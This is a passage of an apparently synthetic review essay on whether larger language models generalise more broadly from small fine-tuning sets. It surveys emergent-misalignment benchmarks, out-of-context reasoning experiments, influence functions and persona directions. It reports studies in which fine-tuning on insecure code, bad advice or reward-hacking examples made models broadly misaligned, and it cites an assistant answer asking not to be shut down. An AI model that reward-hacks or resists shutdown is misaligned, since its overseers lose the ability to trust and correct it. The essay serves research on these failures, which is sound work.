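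Two other studies from 2025 support the idea that size matters below 200 billion parameters, but not that there is a threshold at that point. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found that about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, compared with 0% to 9% for Qwen3-8B, from the same family. But training on insecure code had no effect on the 32-billion-parameter model, so whether this model appears to be above the supposed threshold depends on its training data.

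Taylor and colleagues trained models on about 1,000 examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant satisfies the letter of a task while missing its point. They also saw stronger misalignment in larger models. But the effect was weak or absent in both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, so comparing those two models provides little evidence about how it grows with size.

Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* may point the other way. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of −0.63 between size and the misalignment score in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which they take to mean that the larger models were less misaligned. That reading depends on whether a higher score means more or less misalignment, and they describe its direction as the reverse of their own. The result is weak evidence either way, because the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and the study had only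 about an even chance of detecting a real one. All the models had low rates of misalignment, as one would expect if small models generalise poorly from code.

### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues tried to standardise such comparisons with a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, using the same learning rate and LoRA settings. The datasets included insecure code, wrong answers in mathematics and bad advice on subjects from law to car repair. Twelve of them had a control set with the same prompts but good answers, and the models trained on the control sets hardly changed.

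The test has 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The researchers removed any item on a subject that appeared in the training data. They then expressed the change in each behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave deceptive answers to 70% of the relevant items before training and about 83% afterwards. The rate could have risen by at most 30 points, so a rise of 12 or 13 points counts as a shift of roughly 0.4. The second column of numbers below shows the average shift across behaviours and datasets. The last two columns show how much two of the trained behaviours increased on subjects absent from the training data.

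| Model | Parameters (billions) | Broad shift | Hallucination after training on it | Sycophancy after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
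| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

Domingues and colleagues see no clear relation between model size and the broad shift, and the figures support this, with a rank correlation of −0.12. Comparing models within the same family shows no clear relation either. Qwen3-32B changed slightly less than Qwen3-8B, whereas Chua and colleagues found the opposite after medical training, and the two Gemma-3 models changed by amounts too similar to tell apart.

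Some of these scores are poor evidence about generalisation. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B barely picked up the hallucination and sycophancy they were trained on, so they had little to generalise from those datasets. The checks for these two behaviours are rough, because they use only 23 and 71 items and cover new subjects, and Gemma-4-31B did become more deceptive, so its training had some effect. Still, the two models with the lowest broad shifts also seem to have learned least. Leaving them out changes the rank correlation between size and broad shift from −0.12 with eight models to 0.26 with six, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

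The highest score, from Ministral-3-14B, should also be given less weight. The model lost almost seven percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and many more of its answers became incoherent. The benchmark excludes incoherent answers, but a damaged model may still give more wrong answers that look like misbehaviour. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run. A single run can be misleading, since Schreiber and Goldstein's second run with Llama-3.1-70B had twice the effect of the first.

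EMERGE can't show whether anything new happens near 200 billion parameters, because its largest model has 70 billion. Domingues and colleagues also left out mixture-of-experts models because LoRA works differently on them, and that excluded every open model that Schreiber and Goldstein placed above the threshold. The benchmark does contradict the stronger claim that models below the threshold don't change broadly. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters shifted clearly on subjects outside their training, and more than their controls did.

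Llama-3.3-70B appears in both studies, so size can't explain why its results differ. It showed no consistent effect when Schreiber and Goldstein trained it on insecure code, but had the second-largest shift in EMERGE. The two studies used different training data and tests. Most of the EMERGE datasets consist of bad advice or bad answers instead of code, and its test items are about specific kinds of misbehaviour, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein used open-ended sentences.

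Even with the same training data, the result can depend on the test. Domingues and colleagues also put the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment to their models. After training on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers across the eight models was 0.00, which is consistent with a size threshold. But on the benchmark's own items about social stereotypes, the same models shifted by 0.18 towards discrimination. Testing with only the original eight questions would have suggested that models of up to 70 billion parameters don't generalise from insecure code.

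## Whether smaller models fail to learn the lesson or fail to apply it

A small model trained on thirty examples about email may still promise to call a taxi. If it never learned that it can't reach outside services, clearer or more varied examples could help. But if it states this limit correctly when asked and still promises the taxi, it has learned the lesson but fails to apply it.

The best evidence on whether small models fail to learn the lesson or fail to apply it comes from studies of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines this as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the model's context. For example, a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born has presumably combined two facts internally, her birth year and that year's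 winner. In most of the studies below, researchers taught models a fact through fine-tuning and tested whether it affected the models' behaviour. Several used written descriptions of a behaviour instead of examples, so they provide only limited evidence about the email case.

### A chatbot that answers in German

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then tested whether the models could behave like those chatbots with no description in the prompt. One chatbot, Pangolin, replies in German.

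The researchers wrote a few sentences saying that a chatbot called Pangolin replies in German, then used ChatGPT to reword them until they had 300 versions, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They did the same for nine other chatbots. For three of those nine, they also added 50 demonstrations each of the chatbot carrying out its task, such as replying to questions in French. They added no demonstrations for Pangolin, so the data included none of its replies.

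The test prompt stated that Pangolin had received the input "What's the weather like?", and the model had to write Pangolin's reply. The prompt did not mention German. To succeed, the model had to connect the name with the descriptions and write something like "Es ist sonnig". Six other chatbots without demonstrations had tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, giving a country's international calling code, or always replying "I am helpful, harmless, and honest".

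Varying the wording of the descriptions made a large difference. After training on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got at most 6% of the answers right. The original model got 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 different wordings raised the score to 17%, and adding the demonstrations of the other chatbots raised it to 37%. The demonstrations helped only when the model had also trained on the reworded descriptions.

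The table shows how accuracy varied with size after training on both. It includes the overall score and three of the seven tasks.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | All seven tasks | Set phrase | Opposites | Calling codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
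| LLaMA-1 | 7 | 22% | 76% | 51% | 0% |
| LLaMA-1 | 13 | 23% | 98% | 31% | 0% |

In the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose with every increase in size, and the largest model also did best with each of six other test prompts. The two LLaMA models scored almost the same, but the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller.

Every GPT-3 model scored 0% on Pangolin's own task, which was to reply in German, even though they could write German. In a harder version of the experiment, the prompt referred to Pangolin only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by a company called Latent, and separate training documents linked Latent to Pangolin. Models of every size scored close to zero on the other tasks in this version, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. A model can therefore have learned a description but fail to show it because of how the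 test is worded.

### Reciting without acting

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the models could state what each chatbot does, using prompts that had not appeared in training. With enough data, even the smallest models did this as well as possible. They could say that Pangolin replies in German, but they were much worse than larger models at behaving as described.

In this experiment, the small models had learned the descriptions but mostly failed to apply them. However, the researchers scored the recitations by keyword, so a model could pass by linking "Pangolin" to "German" without understanding anything more. The narrow view of fine-tuning predicts this kind of link. Larger models also needed less data, both to recite the descriptions and to act on them, so a small model trained on only a few descriptions might not be able to recite them either.

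A further experiment suggests that small models may apply a description weakly rather than not at all. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the chatbot data, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was

reward = positive tone (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German.

The prompts were in English and didn't mention German. After 500 updates, the models trained on Pangolin's descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time. Models trained on the same data without those descriptions never found the larger reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so the descriptions must have made German replies a little more likely from the start. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss such a small tendency.

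### Separating skill from use

Small models are also worse at the tasks themselves. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code can't give it, even if it understands what the chatbot is supposed to do. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues put the descriptions in the prompt so that the models didn't have to remember them, and the smaller models still did worse.

One way to separate the two is to divide a model's accuracy when it has to remember the description by its accuracy when the description is in the prompt:

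use of the learned description = accuracy from memory / accuracy with the description in the prompt.

Here is an example with invented figures.

| | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the description in the prompt | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy from memory | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Use of the learned description | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Both large models are four times as accurate from memory as the small one. Model A's gain comes entirely from being better at the tasks, since it uses what it learned no better than the small model does. Model B is 2.5 times as good at the tasks and 1.6 times as good at using the description, which multiply to give the fourfold gain.

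In the actual experiment, this ratio showed no consistent trend with size, so the results can't show that larger GPT-3 models were better at using what they had learned rather than just better at the tasks. Scores on individual tasks also suggest that skill at the tasks mattered. Opposites and calling codes, on which the smallest model scored zero, account for about 70% of the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3.

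Producing the set phrase takes little skill, yet accuracy still rose from 60% to 100% with model size. This is better evidence that larger models apply descriptions more reliably. But the phrase appeared in the descriptions, so a model could produce it by reciting part of what it had read.

### A choice that takes almost no skill

In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) largely avoided the problem by testing a choice between two words. They fine-tuned models on 300 short profiles of teachers, each beginning with "Male" or "Female". In one version, about 80% of the teachers in European countries were men and about 80% of those in African countries were women. The training data also included statements that contradicted this pattern for countries with no profiles, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The researchers then measured how much these statements changed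 the models' choice between "Male" and "Female" for an Italian teacher.

They expressed the effect as a change in log-odds:

effect = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

where p₁ is the probability of the gender that the statements favour, and p₀ is the same probability in a model trained only on the profiles. If p₀ is 20%, an effect of 0.31 raises the probability to 25%, and an effect of 0.52 raises it to 30%. A model that fully followed the statements would reach about 90%.

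The table gives the main result and two variations. In the first variation, the test named a country's capital instead of the country. In the second, the statements used words such as "men" and "women", so the exact words the model had to choose between never appeared alongside the country.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Main test | Capital cities | Different gender words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
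| GPT-3 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 1.46 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 | 13 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

On the main test, the largest GPT-3 responded less than twice as strongly as the smallest, though it has more than 400 times as many parameters. The difference almost vanished, at 0.64 against 0.61, when Meinke and Evans gave the models a reason to trust the statements by adding others that agreed with the profiles. Both Llama-2 models responded more strongly than the largest GPT-3, and the smaller Llama-2 responded most strongly. Differences in training settings between the families may partly explain this. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on the statements, but they found no clear trend.

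Model size may matter more in the variations. When the test named Rome instead of Italy, the effect in the largest GPT-3 was about four times that in the smallest. Larger models may be better at applying a statement when doing so takes an extra step. But when the researchers reversed the step, using statements about large cities and testing on the country, the effect was nearly as large in the smallest GPT-3 (0.18) as in the largest (0.22).

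The weak trend on the main test suggests that skill explains much of the improvement in the chatbot experiment. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, though, because the teacher profiles, unlike the chatbot data, gave models a reason to ignore the statements.

### Working out a fact that no example states

A model that learns about its limits from examples has to work out the general rule itself. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but the model was not told this. After about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the food people eat there.

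They then gave GPT-4 the same data and training settings on four tasks: finding hidden cities, judging how biased a coin is from its tosses, identifying a pair of arithmetic functions, and working out hidden true-or-false values. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring the hidden fact in all four. In three of them it was no better at the training task itself, such as predicting the next coin toss, so stronger in-domain learning doesn't seem to explain the gap. (With hidden cities it was also better at the training task, with a typical error of about 180 kilometres against 280.)

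This is some of the best evidence that a more capable model can learn a broader lesson from the same examples, but it is less clear that size is the reason. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that the architecture and fine-tuning method may also differ. The models learned at least one of the training tasks almost perfectly, but two models with near-perfect scores can still differ in how strongly they have learned a task.

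The study also shows a limit of the ratio in the invented example. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task the researchers tried when up to 200 of the training examples were in its prompt than it did after fine-tuning. Accuracy with the material in the prompt is a reasonable measure of skill when the material is a short description, but a poor one when the model has to piece a fact together from many separate examples.

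### GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reused Pangolin and reversed the test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots. They then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no earlier replies, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of connecting German with the name. But GPT-4o also failed with Albatross, which always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The two models therefore differed on only one of the three chatbots.

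A second experiment combined descriptions with examples. The researchers fine-tuned the models in seven rounds of 50 examples, using answers with more and more words that begin with vowels. After four rounds, 50% of the words written by a copy of GPT-4o that had already read the descriptions began with vowels, while a copy that had not read them needed all seven rounds to reach that level. Reading the descriptions first made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

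Imran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did better because it has more parameters. That is plausible, but they compared only two models. GPT-4o mini's failure to name Pangolin could mean either that it didn't store the descriptions well or that it stored them but didn't connect them with the German replies. Reading a description before further training can help a small model, as it helped the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA discover the reward for German.

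Results from GPT-3 may understate what current models can do. Evans notes that GPT-3 is much weaker than recent models at combining facts, and recommends 2025 experiments in which Ryan Greenblatt found that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out their reasoning. But those models had learned the facts in pretraining. GPT-4o did no better than chance at combining pairs of facts it had learned in fine-tuning, so how a model learned a fact may matter as much as its size.

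### From descriptions to a few examples

A model trained on examples of an assistant declining to send email practises declining, so it doesn't have to turn a description into behaviour. The teacher profiles suggest that learning from examples is much easier. Even the smallest GPT-3 extended the pattern in 300 profiles to new countries on the same continent, while the written statements changed its answers only slightly. Small models' difficulty in acting as Pangolin is therefore a poor guide to how they would handle new requests about email.

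Calling a taxi is a harder case, because the model has to infer from the email examples that it has no access to outside services. This is more like identifying City 50337, where GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 gives some reason to expect larger models to do better. But identifying the hidden cities took thousands of examples, and there are only thirty email examples. A small model that fails on taxis might lack a general idea of its own limits, or it might have the idea and not connect it with the examples, and none of these experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

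A few examples can also change a model broadly without teaching it the expected lesson. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 one-line answers each. One copy learned to name favourite teams from the American South, and the other from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both answered political questions noticeably differently after fine-tuning, but their answers mostly changed in similar ways, with no clear lean to either side.

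Support for gun rights rose in both the Southern and the coastal model, possibly because they had learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do. They had also become less coherent, so some of the change may be noise. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its stronger support for gun rights might have looked like a political inference from its taste in sports.

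Asking a model what it has learned is not a reliable way to find out. A model can describe a habit that its training never named. Evans gives the example of a model that trained on risky financial choices and then called itself "risk-loving". But across nine evaluations, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general, and it detected no improvement in the most advanced models. What a model says can also conflict with what it does. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

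A small model that correctly answers "no" when asked whether it can call a taxi may only be repeating what assistants usually say. The answer would be better evidence that the model learned from the email examples if it had answered "yes" before training on them, and if a copy trained on unrelated examples still answered "yes".

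## Whether larger models share or separate what they learn

Fine-tuning a model on email requests can change how it answers a request for a taxi because it uses some of the same weights for both. A larger model might have more of this overlap because it represents email and taxis as cases of one general idea, or less because it has more room to keep them apart. There is evidence for both possibilities, but little of it comes from fine-tuning on a few examples.

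### What one update does to another answer

Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and let g(x, y) be the gradient of log p(y | x). In the simplest form of training, one step on this example changes the weights by

Δθ = η · g(x, y),

where η is the learning rate. To estimate what this does to another prompt x′ and answer y′, multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of the new answer to that weight, and add up the results:

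change in log p(y′ | x′) ≈ g(x′, y′) · Δθ = η · g(x′, y′) · g(x, y).

The change is the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, the training example's gradient is (3, 4) and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Answer | Gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Effect on the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training example | (3, 4) | 9 + 16 = 25 | Rises by 28% |
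| An answer that uses the weights similarly | (3, 3) | 9 + 12 = 21 | Rises by 23% |
| An answer whose gradient is at right angles | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | No change |

The log-probability of the similar answer rises 84% as much as that of the training example (21 / 25). The learning rate cancels out of this ratio, and so does anything that makes all the gradients longer by the same factor. A larger model with gradients lengthened in this way would learn the examples in fewer steps but wouldn't generalise any more broadly. When two models have learned the examples equally well, size affects how broadly they generalise only if it changes the ratio.

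The rule describes one small step, and the gradients change as training goes on. The effects also depend on the optimiser. Developers usually fine-tune with one called Adam, whose first step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. In the example, both weights would go up equally and the effects on the three answers would be in the ratio 7:6:1, so even the answer with the gradient at right angles would change a little.

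### Why size could push either way

Within one layer of a network, the dot product splits into two factors. Suppose the layer multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights, and let δ record how the answer's log-probability responds to a change in the layer's output. For a single token, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ, so for two prompts

g′ · g = (a′ · a) × (δ′ · δ).

The product a′ · a is large when the layer represents the two prompts similarly, and δ′ · δ is large when both answers need the same change in the layer's output.

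A small model might represent an email request mainly by words such as "send" and "inbox", which have little to do with taxis. If a large model represents email and taxi requests as requests for an outside service, a′ · a is larger. Both requests also call for the same kind of answer, so training on one should improve the model's answer to the other. A shared representation can also make training change answers that should stay the same. If the model represents email and translation requests similarly, and δ′ · δ is negative for declining to send an email and agreeing to translate a paragraph, training it to decline the email makes it less likely to agree to translate.

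The opposite prediction comes from geometry. If a random vector in d dimensions has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. The cosine between two random vectors has the same typical size, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.01 for d = 10,000. If a larger model uses its extra dimensions to give unrelated prompts unrelated representations, fine-tuning on one will barely affect the model's responses to the others.

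Extra dimensions make separation possible but don't guarantee it, and real prompts are far from random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared the first training update in Qwen2.5-14B with the direction that makes misaligned answers on other subjects more likely. A random update had a cosine of 0.0000029 with that direction. Updates from real text had cosines of about 0.02, thousands of times higher, whether the text was insecure code or harmless chat. We therefore can't infer from the number of dimensions whether overlap grows or shrinks with model size.

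### Which training texts affect an answer

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated something close to this dot product in models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much an answer would change if the developer added one more copy of a given text to the training data:

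influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(training text).

H describes curvature, or how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move in each direction. Dividing by H reduces the contribution of directions in which that error rises sharply. Without H, the formula reduces to the first-order rule.

Grosse and colleagues searched the pretraining data for the passages that most influenced an AI assistant's answers. The table shows some of the most influential passages.

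| Answer | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks not to be shut down | A news report that includes the words "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene about a computer that seems lonely |
| A solution to a word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit over clips in an elevator | A worked calculation of an average number of friends |
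| A joke biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | A satire on Brexit |
| A search program with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same kind of search program, in another programming language |

The small model's passages shared words with the answer, while the large model's shared its subject or method. The difference was much smaller for simple facts. For example, when the answer was that people often measure inflation with the consumer price index, even the smallest model's passages contained the relevant information.

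This is what we would expect if larger models represent texts by meaning. But a ranking shows only which passages matter most, not how strongly a lesson carries over. The scores are lower in the larger model (0.096 against 2.570 for the two Bieber passages), but they depend on each model's curvature, so comparing them directly would mean little.

A test with translations comes closer to measuring transfer. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages with the most influence on the shutdown answer, translated the conversation into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same passages on the translations. They did the same for an answer about water. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated answers, but their influence grew with model size. The test measures roughly the ratio in the two-weight example at four model sizes, though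 for only two conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a small share of training passages accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer, but no single passage contributed a sentence's worth of information. The model therefore doesn't appear to answer by combining separate memories of passages.

Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining, not fine-tuning, and could search only part of the training data. Their method, influence functions, is also approximate. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that it performed poorly in most tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably go with a change in its behaviour. These results are a good reason to distrust any single ranking of passages, but they explain less well why the passages become more relevant as models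 grow, since errors in the estimates should tend to obscure that pattern.

### Features shared between languages

Anthropic has also looked for shared representations directly. Its researchers break a model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and measured

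overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either.

If a paragraph activates 100 features in English and 100 in French, and 40 features appear in both sets, the overlap is 40 out of 160 distinct features, or 25%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Feature overlap between languages was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

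The shared features also affect what the model writes. When the researchers suppressed Haiku's features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese too. They had to set the added features to about six times their normal strength, so the experiment probably captured only part of the mechanism.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that overlap rises with the length of the text, so stray activity might have been inflating it. They compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found that the last sentences overlapped more than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This suggests that the measure reflects meaning, although they present the result as preliminary.

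These findings fit Schulman's remark that a model fine-tuned only in English also behaves well in Spanish. But they come from comparing only two models, and Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. They also concern a′ · a and not δ′ · δ, because nobody fine-tuned the models to see whether what they learned would carry over through the shared features. Translation is also an easy case, because a paragraph and its translation mean the same thing, while a request for an email and a request for a taxi share only a general idea.

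### What forgetting can show

If larger models store lessons separately, learning something new should do less damage to what they already know (catastrophic forgetting). According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained models forget less. They suggested that internal representations in larger models are closer to right angles with one another, which would make a′ · a smaller. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) adds that resistance to forgetting also grew with the amount of pretraining data.

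Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, trained two sizes of the T0 model on eight new tasks one after another, including writing haiku and simplifying text. The training also included 1% of the data from earlier tasks. At the end, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 98.0% of the scores of copies each trained on a single task, and the 11-billion-parameter model reached 99.8%.

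Gwern cites this experiment to support the idea that larger models store examples more separately. But Scialom and colleagues credit pretraining rather than scale, and rehearsal clearly mattered, since the smaller model forgot badly without it. The trained model could also combine instructions in ways its training data never did, which would be surprising if it had stored each task separately.

Later results conflict. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger models had more to lose. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the trade-off between new learning and forgetting did not change with size. Larger models started out with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy on a new set of science questions came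 with a substantial loss elsewhere. This second result is strong evidence against separation because it measures how much a model loses for a given amount of new learning.

The amount of training may explain part of the conflict. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting in the Pythia models fell from as much as 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But every model trained on the same amount of new text, so the largest had one seventy-fifth as much per parameter as the smallest. Large models also forgot when trained on more text, and the paper concludes that they had forgotten little before because they were "underfed", not because they were large. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier work in which longer training also removed the advantage of larger models.

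Thirty examples provide very little text per parameter for any current model. If the pattern in Pythia applied to changes of manner, such training should change a very large model less than a small one, but developers report the opposite. The pattern may not apply because a model can change its manner without losing any skill. For example, it could talk like a Victorian on every subject and still be just as good at mathematics.

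*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that too little capacity can also make a model forget when it learns something new, but most of its experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters.

Low forgetting is also poor evidence of separate storage, since shared features can produce it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested several small robot-control models trained from scratch, using a score that is positive when a model forgets. The score fell from 0.110 to 0.026 as the image-processing component grew. With a mid-sized image component and a larger component for language and action, it fell to −0.048, so learning later tasks slightly improved performance on earlier ones. Separate storage would give a score of zero, so the improvement means that the tasks had something in common.

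Forgetting does not follow directly from the first-order rule either. Once a model has learned a task well, its average gradient on that task is close to zero, so small weight changes in any direction do little harm. The damage then depends mostly on curvature, which the rule leaves out. Consistent with this, *Simple and Scalable Strategies* mentions a finding by Mehta and colleagues that pretrained models forget less because their weights lie in flatter regions, where the error rises slowly as the weights move. A larger model in a flatter region would forget less even if it shared every feature between tasks.

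### A persona that fine-tuning can use

Experiments on emergent misalignment show more directly how a shared feature can spread what a model learns in one subject to another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looked for such a feature in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the same speaker as cautious. Because only the description changed, it accounted for any difference in the model's internal activity on the answer.

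For each of four fields, the study kept the four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional space that best captured this difference. The directions from different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. The model therefore represented a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in partly the same way.

Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice prevented broad misalignment, while removing random ones barely changed the rate of misaligned answers (27.5% against 27.7%). Adding the persona directions to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, more than the fine-tuning had. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced none.

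The removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was training on, cutting its rate of doing so from 90% to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. The directions are probably not the only cause of the misalignment either, since removing them from a model that had already been fine-tuned eliminated only 36% of it.

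The study also tested the first-order rule in a real network, which is rarely done. It calculated how the first update on a dataset should change the model's preference for misaligned answers on 75 test prompts, then fine-tuned the model and measured the actual change. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.77 to 0.80, and the predictions still worked after 375 steps.

But most of that movement had little to do with what the examples taught. Training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% more than training on the same code presented as teaching material. Answers to some prompts moved more than answers to others, whatever the training data. A gap between large and small models could arise in the same way, if fine-tuning of any kind changed one of them more than the other.

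These results all come from one model with 14 billion parameters. According to the study, Drake and Eberstadt tried the same kind of removal at two other sizes and also saw misalignment fall, so the mechanism is probably not unique to this model. But the persona directions could explain an effect of size only if they were more widely shared in larger models, or easier for fine-tuning to reach, and neither study shows that.

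### A single added direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, give an even simpler account of broad change. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks like the one with City 50337, where a code name stands for a real city. In many cases, LoRA did little more than add a vector v to the model's internal activity h:

h → h + v.

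The vectors that LoRA added pointed in almost the same direction on a training prompt and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A single vector that Wang and colleagues trained directly, without LoRA, worked at least as well as LoRA in three of the four tasks.

In the formula for one layer, what a model learns from one prompt transfers to another only if the layer's inputs are similar. An added vector can change behaviour more broadly because it has no input to match. Its gradient is δ, so the dot product of the gradients for two prompts is δ′ · δ, and training on one prompt changes any answer that depends on the same direction. For example, a model that learned to choose safe options over risky ones could also describe itself as cautious. The words closest to its added vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Russian, which suggests that training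 had strengthened a concept the model already shared between languages.

The account has exceptions. In the tasks with code names, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only where the code name appeared, so it couldn't affect unrelated conversations. In another task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Training a vector that was added to every prompt taught the model this behaviour well, so even a constant change can have a narrow effect.

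Training more of the network could also make the model generalise less broadly. With LoRA on every layer, the model almost never inferred what the code names stood for, while LoRA on a single well-chosen layer often succeeded, probably because it was less prone to overfitting. However, this result concerns the size of the LoRA, not the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues tested only one model size. A larger model might have a clearer direction for "has no access to outside services", which thirty examples could strengthen. That would explain Schulman's anecdote, but it is conjecture. Even a 12-billion-parameter model has usable directions for risk and caution.

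### Shared manners and separate facts

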